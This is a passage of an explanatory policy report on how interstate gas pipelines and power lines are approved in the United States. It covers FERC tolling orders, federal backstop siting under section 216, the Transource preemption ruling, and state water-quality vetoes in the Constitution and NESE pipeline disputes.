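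### Tolling orders and the Atlantic Sunrise pipeline

The Natural Gas Act requires anyone who wants to challenge a certificate in court to ask FERC for a rehearing first. To guard against delay, Congress allowed objectors to treat the request as denied and go to court if FERC does not act on it within 30 days.

FERC got around this with tolling orders. Within the 30 days, it would grant rehearing "for the limited purpose of further consideration" without ruling on the objection. FERC maintained that this counted as acting, so the deadline no longer applied and it could take as long as it liked to decide. Meanwhile, the certificate stayed in force.

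Courts had accepted the practice since 1969, when energy companies that wanted to reach a judge sooner challenged it and lost. By 2015, the Congressional Research Service was telling Congress that there was no time limit on a rehearing.

The case that ended the practice, *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC*, concerned Atlantic Sunrise, a $3 billion expansion of the Transcontinental Gas Pipe Line Company (Transco) pipeline system. It included about 200 miles of new pipe through southeastern Pennsylvania, across land owned by the Erb and Hoffman families. A case note in the Energy Law Journal, *Allegheny Def. Project v. FERC* (2022), and the Congressional Research Service's *For Whom the FERC Tolls* (2020) describe the sequence of events.

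| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 3, 2017 | FERC grants the certificate |
| Within two weeks | Transco goes to court to take the strip it needs from the families |
| February 10 to March 6 | Environmental groups, and then the families, ask FERC for a rehearing |
| March 13 | FERC's secretary issues one tolling order for all the requests |
| August | A federal district court gives Transco possession of the strip; a week later FERC refuses to suspend the certificate |
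| September | FERC allows construction, ten days after Transco asks |
| December | FERC finally denies the rehearing |
| August 2, 2019 | Three appeals judges reject the challenge; the pipeline is already operating |
| June 30, 2020 | The full appeals court rules on tolling orders |

The families tried to sue in the spring of 2017. FERC and Transco asked the appeals court to dismiss the case as "incurably premature", arguing that FERC had not finished with the matter, even though its decision already allowed Transco to take the families' land. The court later described this as splitting "the atom of finality", because the decision was final for the company but not for the people who objected to it.

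The families' experience was typical. The judges found that over the previous twelve years landowners had sought a rehearing in 39 pipeline construction cases, and FERC had issued a tolling order in all 39. They also looked at 114 pipeline cases between October 2008 and February 2019, and in 64 percent of them FERC had let construction begin before it decided the rehearing requests.

The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit voted 10 to 1 against the practice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *En Banc D.C. Circuit Delivers Big Win for Landowners* reported. Judge Patricia Millett's opinion for the court relied on the wording of the act, which gives FERC four ways to respond to a request: grant it, deny it, or change or cancel the original order without a further hearing. The court held that granting a rehearing requires some engagement with the objection, which an order that only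 delays a decision lacks. FERC asked the judges to defer to its reading of the act, as courts then often did with ambiguous statutes, but they declined because the provision concerned the courts' own jurisdiction, in which an agency has no special expertise. Judge Karen Henderson dissented in part and defended the fifty-year-old precedent.

The court agreed with the families about tolling orders, but they still lost the case because it rejected their challenge to the certificate itself. It held that FERC had not relied on shippers' contracts alone to find a need for the pipeline.

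### What the ruling changed, and what FERC changed back

Landowners now wait at most about two months after FERC issues a certificate before they can challenge it in court, rather than as long as FERC chooses. FERC can still modify its order after its 30-day deadline to act on a rehearing request, until it files the record with the court, typically within 40 days of receiving the petition.

Earlier court review helps landowners less if the company can keep building in the meantime. The appeals court took about 20 months to rule after FERC denied the Atlantic Sunrise rehearing. If it had received the case in the spring of 2017 and taken just as long, it would have ruled around the end of 2018, when the pipeline was already carrying gas. The Energy Law Journal note makes a related point in discussing a concurring opinion by Judge Thomas Griffith: the ruling addressed delayed review but not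 the landowners' other problems, which were uninterrupted construction and the speed with which district courts hand over property.

A few weeks earlier, in June 2020, while the case was pending, FERC had adopted a rule that no company could start building until the commission had decided any rehearing request on its merits. Commissioner Richard Glick, who supported the rule in part, objected that companies could still start taking land in the meantime. He called it "fundamentally unfair" to let a private company start condemning someone's property before the owner could contest the basis for it in court, Utility Dive reported.

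FERC permanently repealed the construction rule on October 7, 2025, after a little over five years. A company that has its other permits may again start digging while objections are pending, as Transco did. Unlike in 2017, FERC can no longer keep objections pending indefinitely. Once the case reaches court, a landowner can ask for the work to be halted, but the company can build until a judge orders it to stop.

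Accountability in the pipeline system has therefore improved since 2017 and worsened since 2020. Affected people can learn FERC's reasons and take part before it decides. Timely review is still the weak part, and it now depends heavily on whether a judge will halt construction. Making construction wait for a first court ruling, or at least for the rehearing, could restore most of what landowners lost without giving any power back to the states. In 2020, Congress was considering a bill that would have required construction to wait for the rehearing.

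### The case for one forum

Defenders of the system think critics compare it with an ideal process rather than with the likely alternative, which would be a different procedure in every state and several more for federal permits, each with its own deadlines and appeals. Blaug and Nichols emphasize that FERC must keep a single record of the federal decisions on a pipeline, and of state decisions made under delegated federal authority, and that anyone can read it online. Challenges to a certificate go straight to a federal appeals court within months, whereas opponents of most other federal projects have up to six years to sue over the environmental review. A former FERC official said a string of separate appeals could kill a project through "a death by a thousand cuts".

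Having one federal agency decide helps developers, but it also helps the public. A family with a farm on the route has one case to follow and one set of rules to learn. Industry representatives and public interest groups both told GAO for its 2013 report that the interstate process was more efficient than the process for pipelines within one state, because FERC led the environmental review. State control does not guarantee more scrutiny. GAO looked at 11 states and found that only five had an agency that must approve the route of an in-state pipeline in advance, so farm owners on a route in the other six had no such decision to contest.

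A single agency can also maintain a specialist staff. According to Blaug and Nichols, FERC has about 200 people working on pipeline certificates, a team that few states could justify for the occasional interstate project. Its staff can consider the needs of a whole region, whereas a state commission generally counts only the benefits to its own residents.

Defenders add that companies rarely need to use eminent domain. In an INGAA survey of 81 projects crossing 15,694 tracts of land, fewer than 2 percent of the easements needed a court's decision. This is weak evidence that owners agreed willingly, because an owner who negotiates with a certificate holder knows that the company can take the land if the talks fail. Many of those owners may have been happy with the price, but the survey results don't distinguish them from owners who saw no point in refusing.

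The strongest arguments for a single forum are its expertise and the lighter burden of taking part. The case for one forum is much weaker as a defense of tolling orders, because they blocked the only route from that forum to the courts. FERC told the appeals court in 2020 that complex objections sometimes need more than 30 days, and that a careful rehearing can settle disputes before they reach a judge. Both points are reasonable, but they support suspending construction during a long rehearing rather than letting construction continue.

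Klass and Rossi accept federal control of pipelines but think FERC should seek out state and local concerns at the start and put the states' environmental data in its record. They expect this to produce better decisions and fewer reversals in court.

The gas record suggests that a single national agency can decide quickly and with expertise, but that people who lose before it need a right to appeal that its own procedures cannot delay. Centralizing the decision does not settle whether a project must wait for that appeal.

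## What happened when states kept power lines and Washington held a reserve power?

Power line regulation developed differently from pipeline regulation, partly because the 1927 ruling left some interstate electricity sales with no regulator. Lawyers call this the Attleboro gap, after the Attleboro Steam & Electric Company in Massachusetts, the only customer that would have paid the higher price Rhode Island had ordered.

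Congress filled the gap with the Federal Power Act of 1935, and went further than it had to. The act also gave FERC's predecessor authority over wholesale sales that states had been regulating, according to the history in *Transource Pennsylvania, LLC v. DeFrank* (2025), a ruling by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. But Congress did not mention siting, so the states kept control of it.

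Leaving power lines to the states made sense in 1935. Power plants usually stood near their customers, and the utility that owned the plant usually also planned the lines, as Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) explains in a paper that argues for a larger federal role. Few lines crossed several states. Gas fields, by contrast, lay far from the cities, and Congress put interstate pipelines under federal control in 1938. Since then electricity has come to resemble gas. It moves over three large networks, and much of the best land for wind and solar farms is far from the people who would use the power.

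The Congressional Research Service concluded in *The Federal Government's Role in Electric Transmission Facility Siting* (2011) that Congress's power over interstate commerce would probably allow it to take over siting. State control of power lines is therefore a political choice, and Congress has mostly left it in place for ninety years.

### Consent from every state on the route

A developer needs approval from each state its line crosses, and in some states from each county. It must usually persuade the state commission to recognize it as a public utility and certify that the line serves the public. Many states also require an environmental review. The developer must complete these steps before it can go to state court to take land that owners will not sell.

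State law often tells the commission to consider only the interests of people and businesses in that state. A commission in the middle of the route can therefore apply its law correctly and still refuse a line that would benefit the region as a whole. One refusal is enough to stop the project, because a line with a gap is useless. Competing power suppliers, as well as landowners, have reason to object. Columbia's center found that a project can take a decade or longer, by which time the market that justified it may have changed.

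The center's paper also makes the case for state control. State commissions know the land, set retail prices and enforce reliability rules, so they have an interest in good planning. They also answer to the people who live along the route, though almost never to the people in other states who would use the power.

### Grain Belt Express

The Grain Belt Express line, for example, would carry wind power about 800 miles from western Kansas, across Missouri and Illinois, to just inside Indiana. Two of those four states have caused nearly all of the project's delay.

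| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Kansas and Indiana give their approvals |
| 2015 | Missouri refuses; Illinois approves |
| 2017 | Missouri refuses again, because counties on the route have not consented |
| 2018 | An Illinois appeals court throws out that state's permit; Missouri's supreme court overturns the 2017 refusal |
| March 2019 | Missouri approves |
| 2021 | Illinois passes a law to help the project |
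| 2023 | Illinois grants a new permit; Missouri approves a revised project |
| August 2024 | The Illinois appeals court throws out the new permit |
| Early 2025 | Missouri's supreme court declines to hear an appeal by farm groups |
| Summer 2025 | The federal government cancels a $4.9 billion loan guarantee |
| January 2026 | The Illinois Supreme Court rejects the main challenge to the permit |

The Grain Belt Express power line needed several rounds of approval in Missouri alone. The Missouri Public Service Commission granted its certificate after the state's supreme court sent the case back. The commission then had to approve the project's sale to the energy company Invenergy, and later an amendment. The state's Farm Bureau, soybean growers and cattlemen challenged the amendment in court and lost in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *In the Matter of the Application of Grain Belt Express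 LLC* (2025). Farmers had objected strongly to Invenergy's use of eminent domain. The company eventually offered 110 percent of market value for land, but the lawsuits continued, according to the Niskanen Center's *Transource Pennsylvania v. DeFrank*.

The second Illinois reversal concerned financing (NPR Illinois, *State appeals court tosses proposal for new transmission line in central Illinois*, 2024). The state commission had accepted that Invenergy would raise the money after it had its permits. Justice Randy Moore of the appeals court called this "putting the cart before the horse", according to Legal Newsline, and required proof of financing first. That put the developer in a difficult position, since few lenders will commit billions of dollars to a line that has no permit. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed with Moore's court by 6 to 0, even though the project had lost its federal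 loan guarantee (NPR Illinois, 2026). But the justices sent the remaining objections back to the appeals court, Capitol News Illinois reported, so the case continued.

The states did fairly well on accountability. Landowners could take part before each decision, and judges heard their objections before anyone built on their land, which did not happen for the families on the Atlantic Sunrise pipeline. But the process was slow. Thirteen years after Kansas approved the line, its developer was still defending a permit in Illinois, and the people who might have bought the power had no vote in any of the decisions.

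State control does not always produce this result. In December 2026, Thompson's *PSC approves North Plains Connector project* reported that North Dakota's commission had approved another long-distance line. The project would link three separate grids and had backing from the Energy Department and several utilities, but it still depended on the states, according to Canary Media's *This novel power line could link 3 grids across 3 time zones*.

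### The reserve power Congress created in 2005

In August 2003 a blackout cut power across the northeastern United States and part of Canada, in some places for days. Congress responded two years later by adding section 216 to the Federal Power Act, which gave FERC its first authority over the siting of power lines. It was a backstop, available only in certain places and only after a state had had its turn:

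1. **Corridor.** The Energy Department studies where the grid is too congested and may designate such an area a National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor. Outside a corridor FERC has no siting power.
2. **State application.** The developer applies to the state in the usual way.
3. **Trigger.** FERC may step in if the state has "withheld approval for more than 1 year", or has approved the line on conditions that make it uneconomic or useless. It may also act if state law does not let the commission approve the line or consider benefits to other states, or does not let the developer apply because it has no retail customers there.
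4. **Federal permit.** FERC must find, among other things, that the line would significantly reduce congestion and serve the public interest.
5. **Land.** The permit holder can use eminent domain if an owner will not sell.

If the Energy Department designates the corridor after the developer applies to the state, the year runs from the designation. The Congressional Research Service expected most federal cases to depend on the one-year trigger, because the other triggers rarely apply. This made the meaning of "withheld" very important.

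### Does a refusal count as withholding approval?

In 2006 FERC decided that it could permit a power line if the developer had no state approval after a year, whether the state had refused or simply failed to decide. Commissioner Suedeen Kelly dissented. She thought the rule left states with a false choice: "either issue a permit, or we'll do it for them."

Two state commissions and two community groups took FERC to court and won. In *Piedmont Environmental Council v. FERC*, Judge Michael (2009) wrote for two of the three judges on a panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for five states from Maryland to South Carolina. He began with the statute's phrase "withheld approval for more than 1 year". He reasoned that a state can keep withholding approval for more than a year, but a denial happens once and ends the application, so "denied approval for more than 1 year" would make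 no sense.

Michael read all the other triggers as covering states that could not decide or that had misused their power by attaching impossible conditions. Under FERC's much broader reading, a state would have lost its authority unless it approved every line in a corridor. He thought Congress would have said so if it had wanted that.

FERC reasonably replied that Congress could hardly have meant to let it override ruinous conditions but not an outright refusal with the same effect. Michael answered that a state uses its traditional power legitimately when it refuses openly, but not when it approves a line on impossible terms. The distinction has some merit, because a developer can challenge the reasons for an open refusal in state court but has much less to appeal when a commission never decides.

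Judge William Traxler dissented on this point. Section 216 also allows three or more neighboring states to form a compact with its own siting agency, and FERC can then issue permits only if the members disagree. Traxler asked why Congress would have required a compact's members to agree in order to keep FERC out if any single state could do so by refusing a permit. Michael answered that a compact gives its members extra protection, because FERC cannot step in even when the compact's agency is slow or attaches impossible conditions.

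Michael probably had the better reading of the text. But it gave states an odd incentive to refuse a line within a year and keep the decision, because a state still studying the line after a year could lose the decision to FERC. The ruling bound FERC only in the Fourth Circuit's states. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2010.

### How the corridors fell

By then the Energy Department had designated two corridors, both in October 2007. One was in the Southwest. The other covered all of New Jersey and Delaware, much of five nearby states from New York to Virginia, and a corner of Ohio. Critics complained that corridors this large would draw the federal government into many local decisions.

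In February 2011 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, struck down both designations. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions on the National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor Designation Process* gives two grounds for the ruling, either of which would have been enough. First, the department had not properly consulted the states, as section 216 required. It had invited comments, but the judges held that Congress wanted it to confer with the states. It had also withheld modeling data that the states needed to take part. Second, the department had done no environmental review, although the court considered the designations a major federal action.

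The department could have avoided both failures by sharing its data and talking to state officials before drawing the map, which would probably have delayed it by months. Instead, it lost the corridors after more than three years, and FERC lost all its siting power with them.

Joseph Kelliher, FERC's departing chair, had already told the Senate in 2009 that the scheme "promises years of litigation, while diffusing responsibility" for siting. He wanted Congress to give FERC exclusive power over siting interstate lines, as it has for gas pipelines. State regulators opposed this, and Congress did not act on siting for another twelve years.

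### The repair of 2021 and Order 1977

In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress settled the question in *Piedmont* by adding a state's refusal to the list of triggers. The law also let the Energy Department designate areas that it expects to become congested, as well as those that already are. But FERC must find that a developer has made good-faith efforts to deal with landowners and others before the developer can take land.

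FERC put these changes into effect with Order 1977, issued in May 2024. Its most important choice was to drop a proposal that would have let developers begin the federal pre-filing process while a state was still considering the line. States had objected to it. A developer must therefore go through the state first and can turn to FERC only when one of the triggers applies. If the trigger is delay, the developer must wait at least a year. Pre-filing, the application and the environmental review all come afterward. A gas company that starts at FERC may have its certificate, or be close to it, in the time a power line developer needs to get through both the state and federal stages.

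Landowners got more protection than they have on gas pipelines. A developer that follows FERC's voluntary code of conduct must give owners information about the project within three business days of first contacting them, and a developer that rejects the code must show that its own method is at least as good. FERC also bars construction, subject to time limits, while a request for rehearing that opposes the line is pending. It had a similar rule for gas pipelines until 2025. Order 1977-A, a rehearing order FERC issued in October 2024, requires developers that need to cross tribal land to explain how they will obtain consent.

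None of these protections has yet helped a landowner, because no one has used the process. FERC has never issued a permit under section 216.

### A backstop without corridors

FERC still could not act without a corridor. The Energy Department began looking for new ones in December 2023, this time planning smaller areas around lines that developers were already working on. It published ten candidates in May 2024 and cut the list to three that December, as RTO Insider's *DOE Cuts NIETC List from 10 to 3 High-priority Transmission Corridors* reported. One was near Lake Erie, one was in the Southwest, and the third was meant to improve tribal access to energy.

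On August 12, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright canceled all three proposed corridors. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces Cancellation of Three Proposed National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors* (2026), he blamed a "climate-alarmist agenda" that disregarded local communities. The department's technical explanation, *National Interest Electric Transmission Corridor Designation Process*, lists public concern, the loss of a federal funding program, and a lack of developers who had expressed interest in using FERC's backstop authority.

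Politics affected the decision to cancel the corridors. A month earlier, the U.S. Department of Energy had described a "pressing need" for more lines, partly to supply data centers, in *DOE's Office of Electricity Publishes 2026 Draft National Transmission Needs Study* (2026). The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, argued in *DOE cancellation of national transmission corridors undermines effort to build a stronger* (2026) that the country would need every available tool. But the National Association of Counties had passed a resolution against the corridors that year because they threatened local power over land use, according to its *U.S. Department of Energy announces cancellation of National Interest Electric Transmission Corridors*.

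But the lack of interest from developers is probably the most revealing of the department's reasons. A developer that uses the backstop must spend a year or more before a state commission and then start again at FERC, with lawsuits likely at both stages. The same commission also regulates a utility's other business, including the prices it can charge. For similar reasons, gas companies rarely sue agencies over late permits.

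Some members of Congress want a different design. A discussion draft published by Senator Padilla's office would let FERC itself find that a particular line is necessary in the national interest, based on the benefits it would bring.

### Pennsylvania and the Transource line

While section 216 went unused, a court limited the states' power in another way. The case concerned congestion on the border between Pennsylvania and Maryland, which trapped cheap electricity on the Pennsylvania side and forced Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., to run more expensive plants. PJM, which runs the grid in a 13-state region and plans its major lines under FERC's rules, was responsible for fixing this. It asked for proposals in October 2014 and chose one from the company Transource that included two new lines across the border.

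PJM judged the project by a formula that FERC had approved. The formula adds up the savings over 15 years in places where wholesale power would get cheaper, and a project qualifies if those savings exceed 1.25 times its construction cost. The formula leaves out places where power would get more expensive. FERC thought this reasonable because those places would not have to pay for the line.

The omission mattered a great deal for Pennsylvania. PJM expected savings of up to $845 million from a project that would cost at least $509 million to build. But customers elsewhere, including those in central and eastern Pennsylvania, would pay up to $812 million more for power, because more of their cheap electricity could be sent to other areas. An administrative law judge for the state's Public Utility Commission subtracted the increases from the savings and found a net benefit of about $32 million.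 The judge also found that congestion on these lines had fallen from $487 million in 2014 to around $20 million a year or less. The commission agreed that the project was not needed and refused it in 2021.

Transource sued in federal court and won, and the Third Circuit affirmed on September 5, 2025. Pennsylvania argued that it had only used its siting power, which Congress had addressed only in section 216. The judges accepted that siting belongs to the states, but held that the reason for a refusal matters. FERC had considered counting the price increases and decided against it. If a state could reject a regional line by redoing that calculation, the regional plan could not check self-interest as it was designed to. This is conflict preemption, because the state's decision obstructed a federal goal.

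Under the ruling, Pennsylvania may still refuse a regional line for reasons such as safety or environmental harm. It can probably also still judge the need for lines that utilities plan outside the regional process, which make up the great majority of lines. On the fall in congestion, the judges said that PJM reviews its projects every year and anyone who thinks a line is out of date can complain to FERC.

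That answer is legally tidy but weak on accountability. A Pennsylvania farmer still gets notice, a state hearing and a chance to go to court before losing any land. But the farmer can no longer defeat the line at the hearing by showing that the region does not need it, which is many opponents' main argument. They would have to take that argument to PJM or FERC, where few landowners have any experience.

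The decision also shows how little preemption can achieve without a federal permit. The court could cancel Pennsylvania's refusal, but it could not approve the line, and neither could FERC, because there was no corridor. So the project went back to the commission that had rejected it. PA Environment Digest's *PUC Sets Aug. 19 Telephonic Prehearing On The Transource 230 kV Transmission* (2026) reported that the commission had scheduled a new proceeding on the Franklin County line, with a first conference in August 2026, almost twelve years after PJM asked for proposals. The commission could refuse again on other grounds. Its administrative law judge had already found that Transource had not shown it would protect natural resources or minimize environmental harm.

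After the ruling, the state's attorney general and consumer advocate tried to join the case, but the Third Circuit turned them down without explanation. They asked the Supreme Court to review that denial in a petition, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Sunday v. Transource* (2026), that raised only their right to take part. The justices therefore decided nothing about preemption when they declined to hear it on June 8, 2026, according to the docket of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sunday v. Transource Pennsylvania, LLC* (2026). The ruling binds only the Third Circuit's states, and courts elsewhere could disagree.

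Critics have warned that states might now pull their utilities out of regional grids such as PJM to recover the power to judge need. The threat is plausible because FERC encouraged utilities to join these organizations but did not order them to. Leaving might not restore that power, however, because FERC requires even utilities outside these organizations to take part in regional planning, and another court could apply the Third Circuit's reasoning to those plans too. A state that left would also risk losing the benefits of sharing power with its neighbors. Even so, the system depends partly on voluntary membership, so it eventually has to respond to its members' concerns.

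### How much of the slow building is about siting?

According to commonly quoted figures, the United States completed nearly 4,000 miles of high-capacity power lines in 2013 and 888 miles in 2024. Supporters of federal siting see this decline as evidence for their position, since gas pipelines did not depend on the states in the same way.

States controlled siting in both years, so state control cannot by itself explain the fall. And 2013 was unusual because Texas was finishing a large set of lines to its western wind farms. These lines stayed within the state, on a grid that serves only Texas, so one commission could approve the routes. The same commission also spread the cost over all the customers on that grid. Because Texas solved both problems at once, its success doesn't show whether route approval or cost sharing was holding other places back.

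For lines on a shared regional grid, disputes over who pays are probably at least as important as disputes over siting. A gas company finds customers before it applies to build a pipeline, and their contracts pay for it. Electricity spreads over the whole network, so a new line helps many people who never signed a contract for it, and regulators have to decide how much each should contribute. State regulators linked the two issues in 2009, when their national association asked Congress not to give FERC more siting power over interstate lines unless the states on the route first agreed on how to share costs.

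The Transource case suggests that even this might not be enough. FERC had spared the areas that would lose their cheap power from paying for construction, but Pennsylvania still refused to approve the line because its customers would pay more for electricity. The siting dispute was largely about money, and a payment to those customers from the places that gained might have settled it sooner than changing who issues the permit. However, Pennsylvania also doubted that the line would produce the promised savings, which gave it less reason to accept such a payment.

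Grain Belt Express, by contrast, shows that siting can delay a power line even without a dispute over cost-sharing. Its developer planned to recover the cost from customers who bought space on the line, much as a pipeline company does, so the states did not have to agree on how to divide it. The project still spent more than a decade on permits.

Established utilities have their own reasons not to build long lines. FERC concluded in 2007 that a utility with its own power plants has no incentive to expand the grid for more efficient competitors. In 2011 it required utilities to give up their right of first refusal on new regional lines, which may have made local projects more attractive to them. In 2022 it observed that most transmission spending since 2011 had gone into local facilities. Federal siting would do little to change this, because FERC can only approve a line that somebody has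 proposed.

The federal government also has not always used the powers it had. Another 2005 provision let the Energy Department join private developers in building lines without state permits, but the leading project failed after political intervention, according to Columbia's center. Federal agencies that sell power from government dams can also build lines without most state approvals.

A reserve power over state decisions has little effect if using it takes longer than bargaining with the state, or if the officials who hold it do not want to use it. When a state refuses because its residents would bear the burdens while other people benefit, moving the decision to a higher level of government may overrule the objection without addressing it.

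## What can a state still block inside a federal permit system?

State authority over water quality is the main exception to FERC's control over interstate gas pipelines. A company that cannot get a required state water quality certification cannot build, even if it holds a federal certificate and has already taken the land. New York has used this power to hold up two pipelines for years after FERC approved them.

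### How the veto works

Section 401 of the Clean Water Act covers anyone who wants a federal license or permit for an activity that may cause a discharge into navigable waters. That includes dam owners as well as pipeline companies. The applicant must ask the state where the discharge would begin to certify that the project will meet its water quality standards. The state has four possible responses:

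- It can certify the project.
- It can certify the project with conditions, which then become part of the federal license.
- It can deny certification, which stops the project unless a court overturns the denial.
- It can fail to act. If the state does not act within a reasonable time, which may not exceed one year from receiving the request, it waives its authority and the project goes ahead without certification.

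FERC cannot step in when a state refuses certification under section 401, although it can when a state refuses a power line. The state loses its section 401 power only if it fails to act in time.

A company can challenge a state's denial in a federal appeals court. If it thinks the state took too long, it goes to FERC instead, because the D.C. Circuit has held that a state that misses its deadline has already waived its authority. FERC therefore decides whether a state can still block a pipeline that FERC itself has approved, although opponents can appeal that decision.

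### Restarting the clock

A year can be a short time to review a long pipeline. For the Constitution Pipeline, a 125-mile line from Pennsylvania into upstate New York, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation received tens of thousands of pages from the company and 15,000 public comments. States and applicants dealt with the deadline by agreeing that the applicant would withdraw and refile its request, which gave the state another year. Applicants often preferred this to a denial. FERC disliked the practice but allowed it, even when the refiling was "formulaic or perfunctory."

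The D.C. Circuit ended this on January 25, 2019, in *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC*, which concerned PacifiCorp's dams in Oregon and California. PacifiCorp needed a new federal license. Under a settlement meant to lead to the removal of several dams, it withdrew and resubmitted its certification requests every year with an identical one-page letter. It did this for more than a decade, while it could keep running the dams on annual licenses. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, which was not a party to the settlement, sued.

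The judges held that the letters "were not new requests at all" and that both states had waived their authority. They reasoned that such deals could delay a federal license indefinitely and let states control whether and when FERC issued one. They did not decide how different a second request must be to start a new one-year review period.

The tribe had sued because the states and a company had stalled a federal decision. Within weeks, the ruling became a pipeline company's best argument against a state's denial.

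### The Constitution Pipeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 13, 2013 | Constitution applies to FERC for a certificate |
| August 22, 2013 | New York receives its request for water quality certification |
| May 9, 2014 | Constitution withdraws and resubmits the request |
| December 2, 2014 | FERC grants the certificate, but construction must wait for state certification or proof of waiver |
| April 27, 2015 | Constitution withdraws and resubmits again |
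| April 22, 2016 | New York denies certification |
| 2017 | The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upholds the denial |
| January 11, 2018 | FERC finds that New York did not waive its authority |
| August 28, 2019 | After *Hoopa Valley*, FERC reverses itself and finds a waiver |
| February 2020 | The developers cancel the project; the certificate lapses in December |
| November 18, 2021 | The Second Circuit throws out both the certificate and the waiver finding |
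| May 2025 | Constitution applies to New York again |
| November 2025 | It withdraws the application |
| December 19, 2025 | It asks FERC to reissue the certificate and reaffirm the waiver |
| January 23, 2026 | FERC lets the new petition proceed under the old case number |
| May 19, 2026 | FERC dismisses requests for rehearing; environmental groups sue the same evening |

FERC approved the line in less than 18 months, while New York took 32 months to refuse it. New York still met its one-year deadline if each refiling started a new one-year period. The applicant refiled for the second time 12 days before a year had passed since the first refiling, and New York denied the application five days before the next deadline.

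In 2017 the Second Circuit upheld New York's denial because Constitution Pipeline had not supplied relevant information the state had asked for. The judges said they had no jurisdiction over the claim that the state had been too slow, and the Supreme Court left their ruling in place in 2018.

FERC's *Order on Voluntary Remand* (2019) sets out both sides of the waiver dispute. New York argued that *Hoopa Valley* concerned a written contract to do nothing, while its own staff had worked on the application throughout. It also argued that Constitution Pipeline had refiled by choice, to avoid a likely denial. FERC replied that an informal understanding was enough and that the state's reasons for delay did not matter. In two identical letters, Constitution attributed the refiling to New York's request for more time. The state wrote in its own press release that the company had resubmitted its application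 "with no changes or modifications."

FERC had the stronger argument once *Hoopa Valley* was the law, because the statute sets a one-year limit and makes no exception for difficult work. But the result was harsh. A federal court had found that Constitution left out information the state needed, and FERC's order gave the state's denial on that ground "no legal significance." Opponents also pointed out that Constitution had gone along with the refilings and asserted waiver only after it lost.

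States now have a reason to deny an incomplete application before the one-year deadline instead of asking for the missing information. Power line regulators had a similar incentive after the *Piedmont* ruling. An applicant may gain by answering questions slowly while the deadline approaches.

### How a canceled pipeline came back

Even after FERC found waiver, the developers faced more lawsuits and gave up on the pipeline in early 2020. Most parties then accepted that FERC's certificate should be vacated, but FERC wanted to keep its waiver finding as a precedent. The Second Circuit sided with the environmental groups and vacated both, as Mindock (2021) reported in *2nd Circ. Kills All Approvals For $683M NY Pipeline*. An attorney for one of the groups said Constitution could no longer "do anything to revive the project."

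This order came on November 18, 2021, according to the court's docket as recorded in Climate Litigation Database's *Catskill Mountainkeeper, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*. Some later accounts, including Oil & Gas Watch's *New York environmental regulators seek dismissal of Constitution Pipeline* (2026), date it to 2022.

Williams revived its Constitution pipeline project after Donald Trump returned to office. New York repeatedly asked for more information about the 2025 application and was not satisfied with the answers, according to Santomauro-Stenzel in *Constitution Revives 125-Mile Pipeline Push, Faces Criticism*. Constitution withdrew the application in November and told FERC a month later that the state had lost its authority over the project years before. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the company was "now claiming it did not need to apply at all."

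The dispute is now about whether the 2021 order closed the matter. New York's attorney general told FERC that it would exceed its jurisdiction by reopening the old case. FERC's commissioners answered that nothing in the law or the court's order barred a party from filing in a "defunct" case. Opponents have since brought three challenges in the Second Circuit, and FERC's *Catskill Mountainkeeper, Inc., et al* (2026) lists a motion to dismiss all three.

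In August, FERC's staff published an environmental assessment, which is shorter than the full impact statement New York had demanded. The environmental group BEAT (2026) noted that more than a decade had passed since the original review and questioned whether the new one contained enough current information. More than 13 years after the first application, the company and the state still disagree about whether New York has any power over the project.

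### The pipeline New York refused and then approved

The Northeast Supply Enhancement project (NESE) has a similar history but a different outcome. Transco, the Williams subsidiary that built Atlantic Sunrise, is the developer of the project, which would carry Pennsylvania gas to Brooklyn, Queens and Long Island, partly through a 23.5-mile pipe under Raritan Bay, between New Jersey and New York. FERC granted a certificate in May 2019, after concluding that the harm to marine life from stirred-up sediment would be temporary and minor. New York disagreed and denied certification three times, most recently in 2020. New Jersey also refused.

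Transco applied again on May 30, 2025, and both states approved the project on November 7. New York's approval reversed a position it had held for years.

New York had given three main reasons for its 2020 denial, and the Second Circuit's *Raritan Baykeeper, Inc. v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation* (2026) describes how the state dealt with each. The first concerned hard clams, which are sensitive to sediment contaminated with mercury and copper. Transco wanted a 500-foot zone around its work in which pollution could temporarily exceed state limits. The state had rejected this near clam beds, but accepted it in 2025 with a ban on disturbing sediment there in June and July. Transco had also corrected its estimate of the clams' density from 69.6 per square foot to 3.7, and state staff checked the raw data.

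The second concerned how much sediment would escape when a machine buried the pipe by loosening the seabed with water jets. Transco had estimated 5 percent, while models for comparable projects had assumed 25 to 30 percent. By 2025 those projects were finished and had lost far less sediment than their models predicted. Lastly, New York had questioned a plan to bury the pipe four feet deep instead of six. It now accepted that the six-foot standard existed mainly for high-voltage cables and that digging deeper would stir up more sediment.

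Environmental groups argued that New York's complete reversal needed a fuller justification than an ordinary decision, and that the state had relied on documents it never put out for public comment. On August 21, 2026, three judges rejected both arguments. They held that an agency that changes its mind must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, and that New York had done so. The ruling does not bind later courts.

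The groups' appeal did not ask the court to decide whether politics explained the change. Oil & Gas Watch's *New York denies zombie pipeline again* reports that the Trump administration let construction of a large wind farm off Long Island resume in May 2025, and said this was part of a deal in which Hochul would drop the state's opposition to gas pipelines. Misdary (2026), in *US appeals court deals blow to natural gas pipeline*, also reported that both states fast-tracked NESE under federal pressure. The state might never have reopened the question without that pressure and still have reached a defensible answer on engineering grounds. A court that reviews an agency's written reasons can test only whether the answer is defensible.

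On September 8, 18 days after the New York ruling, however, the Third Circuit threw out New Jersey's approval as "arbitrary and capricious" and sent the matter back to the state (DiFilippo, 2026, *Federal judges revoke key permit for natural gas pipeline project*). A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), one of the groups that sued, said New Jersey had not made sure that the project would meet all the state's water quality standards.

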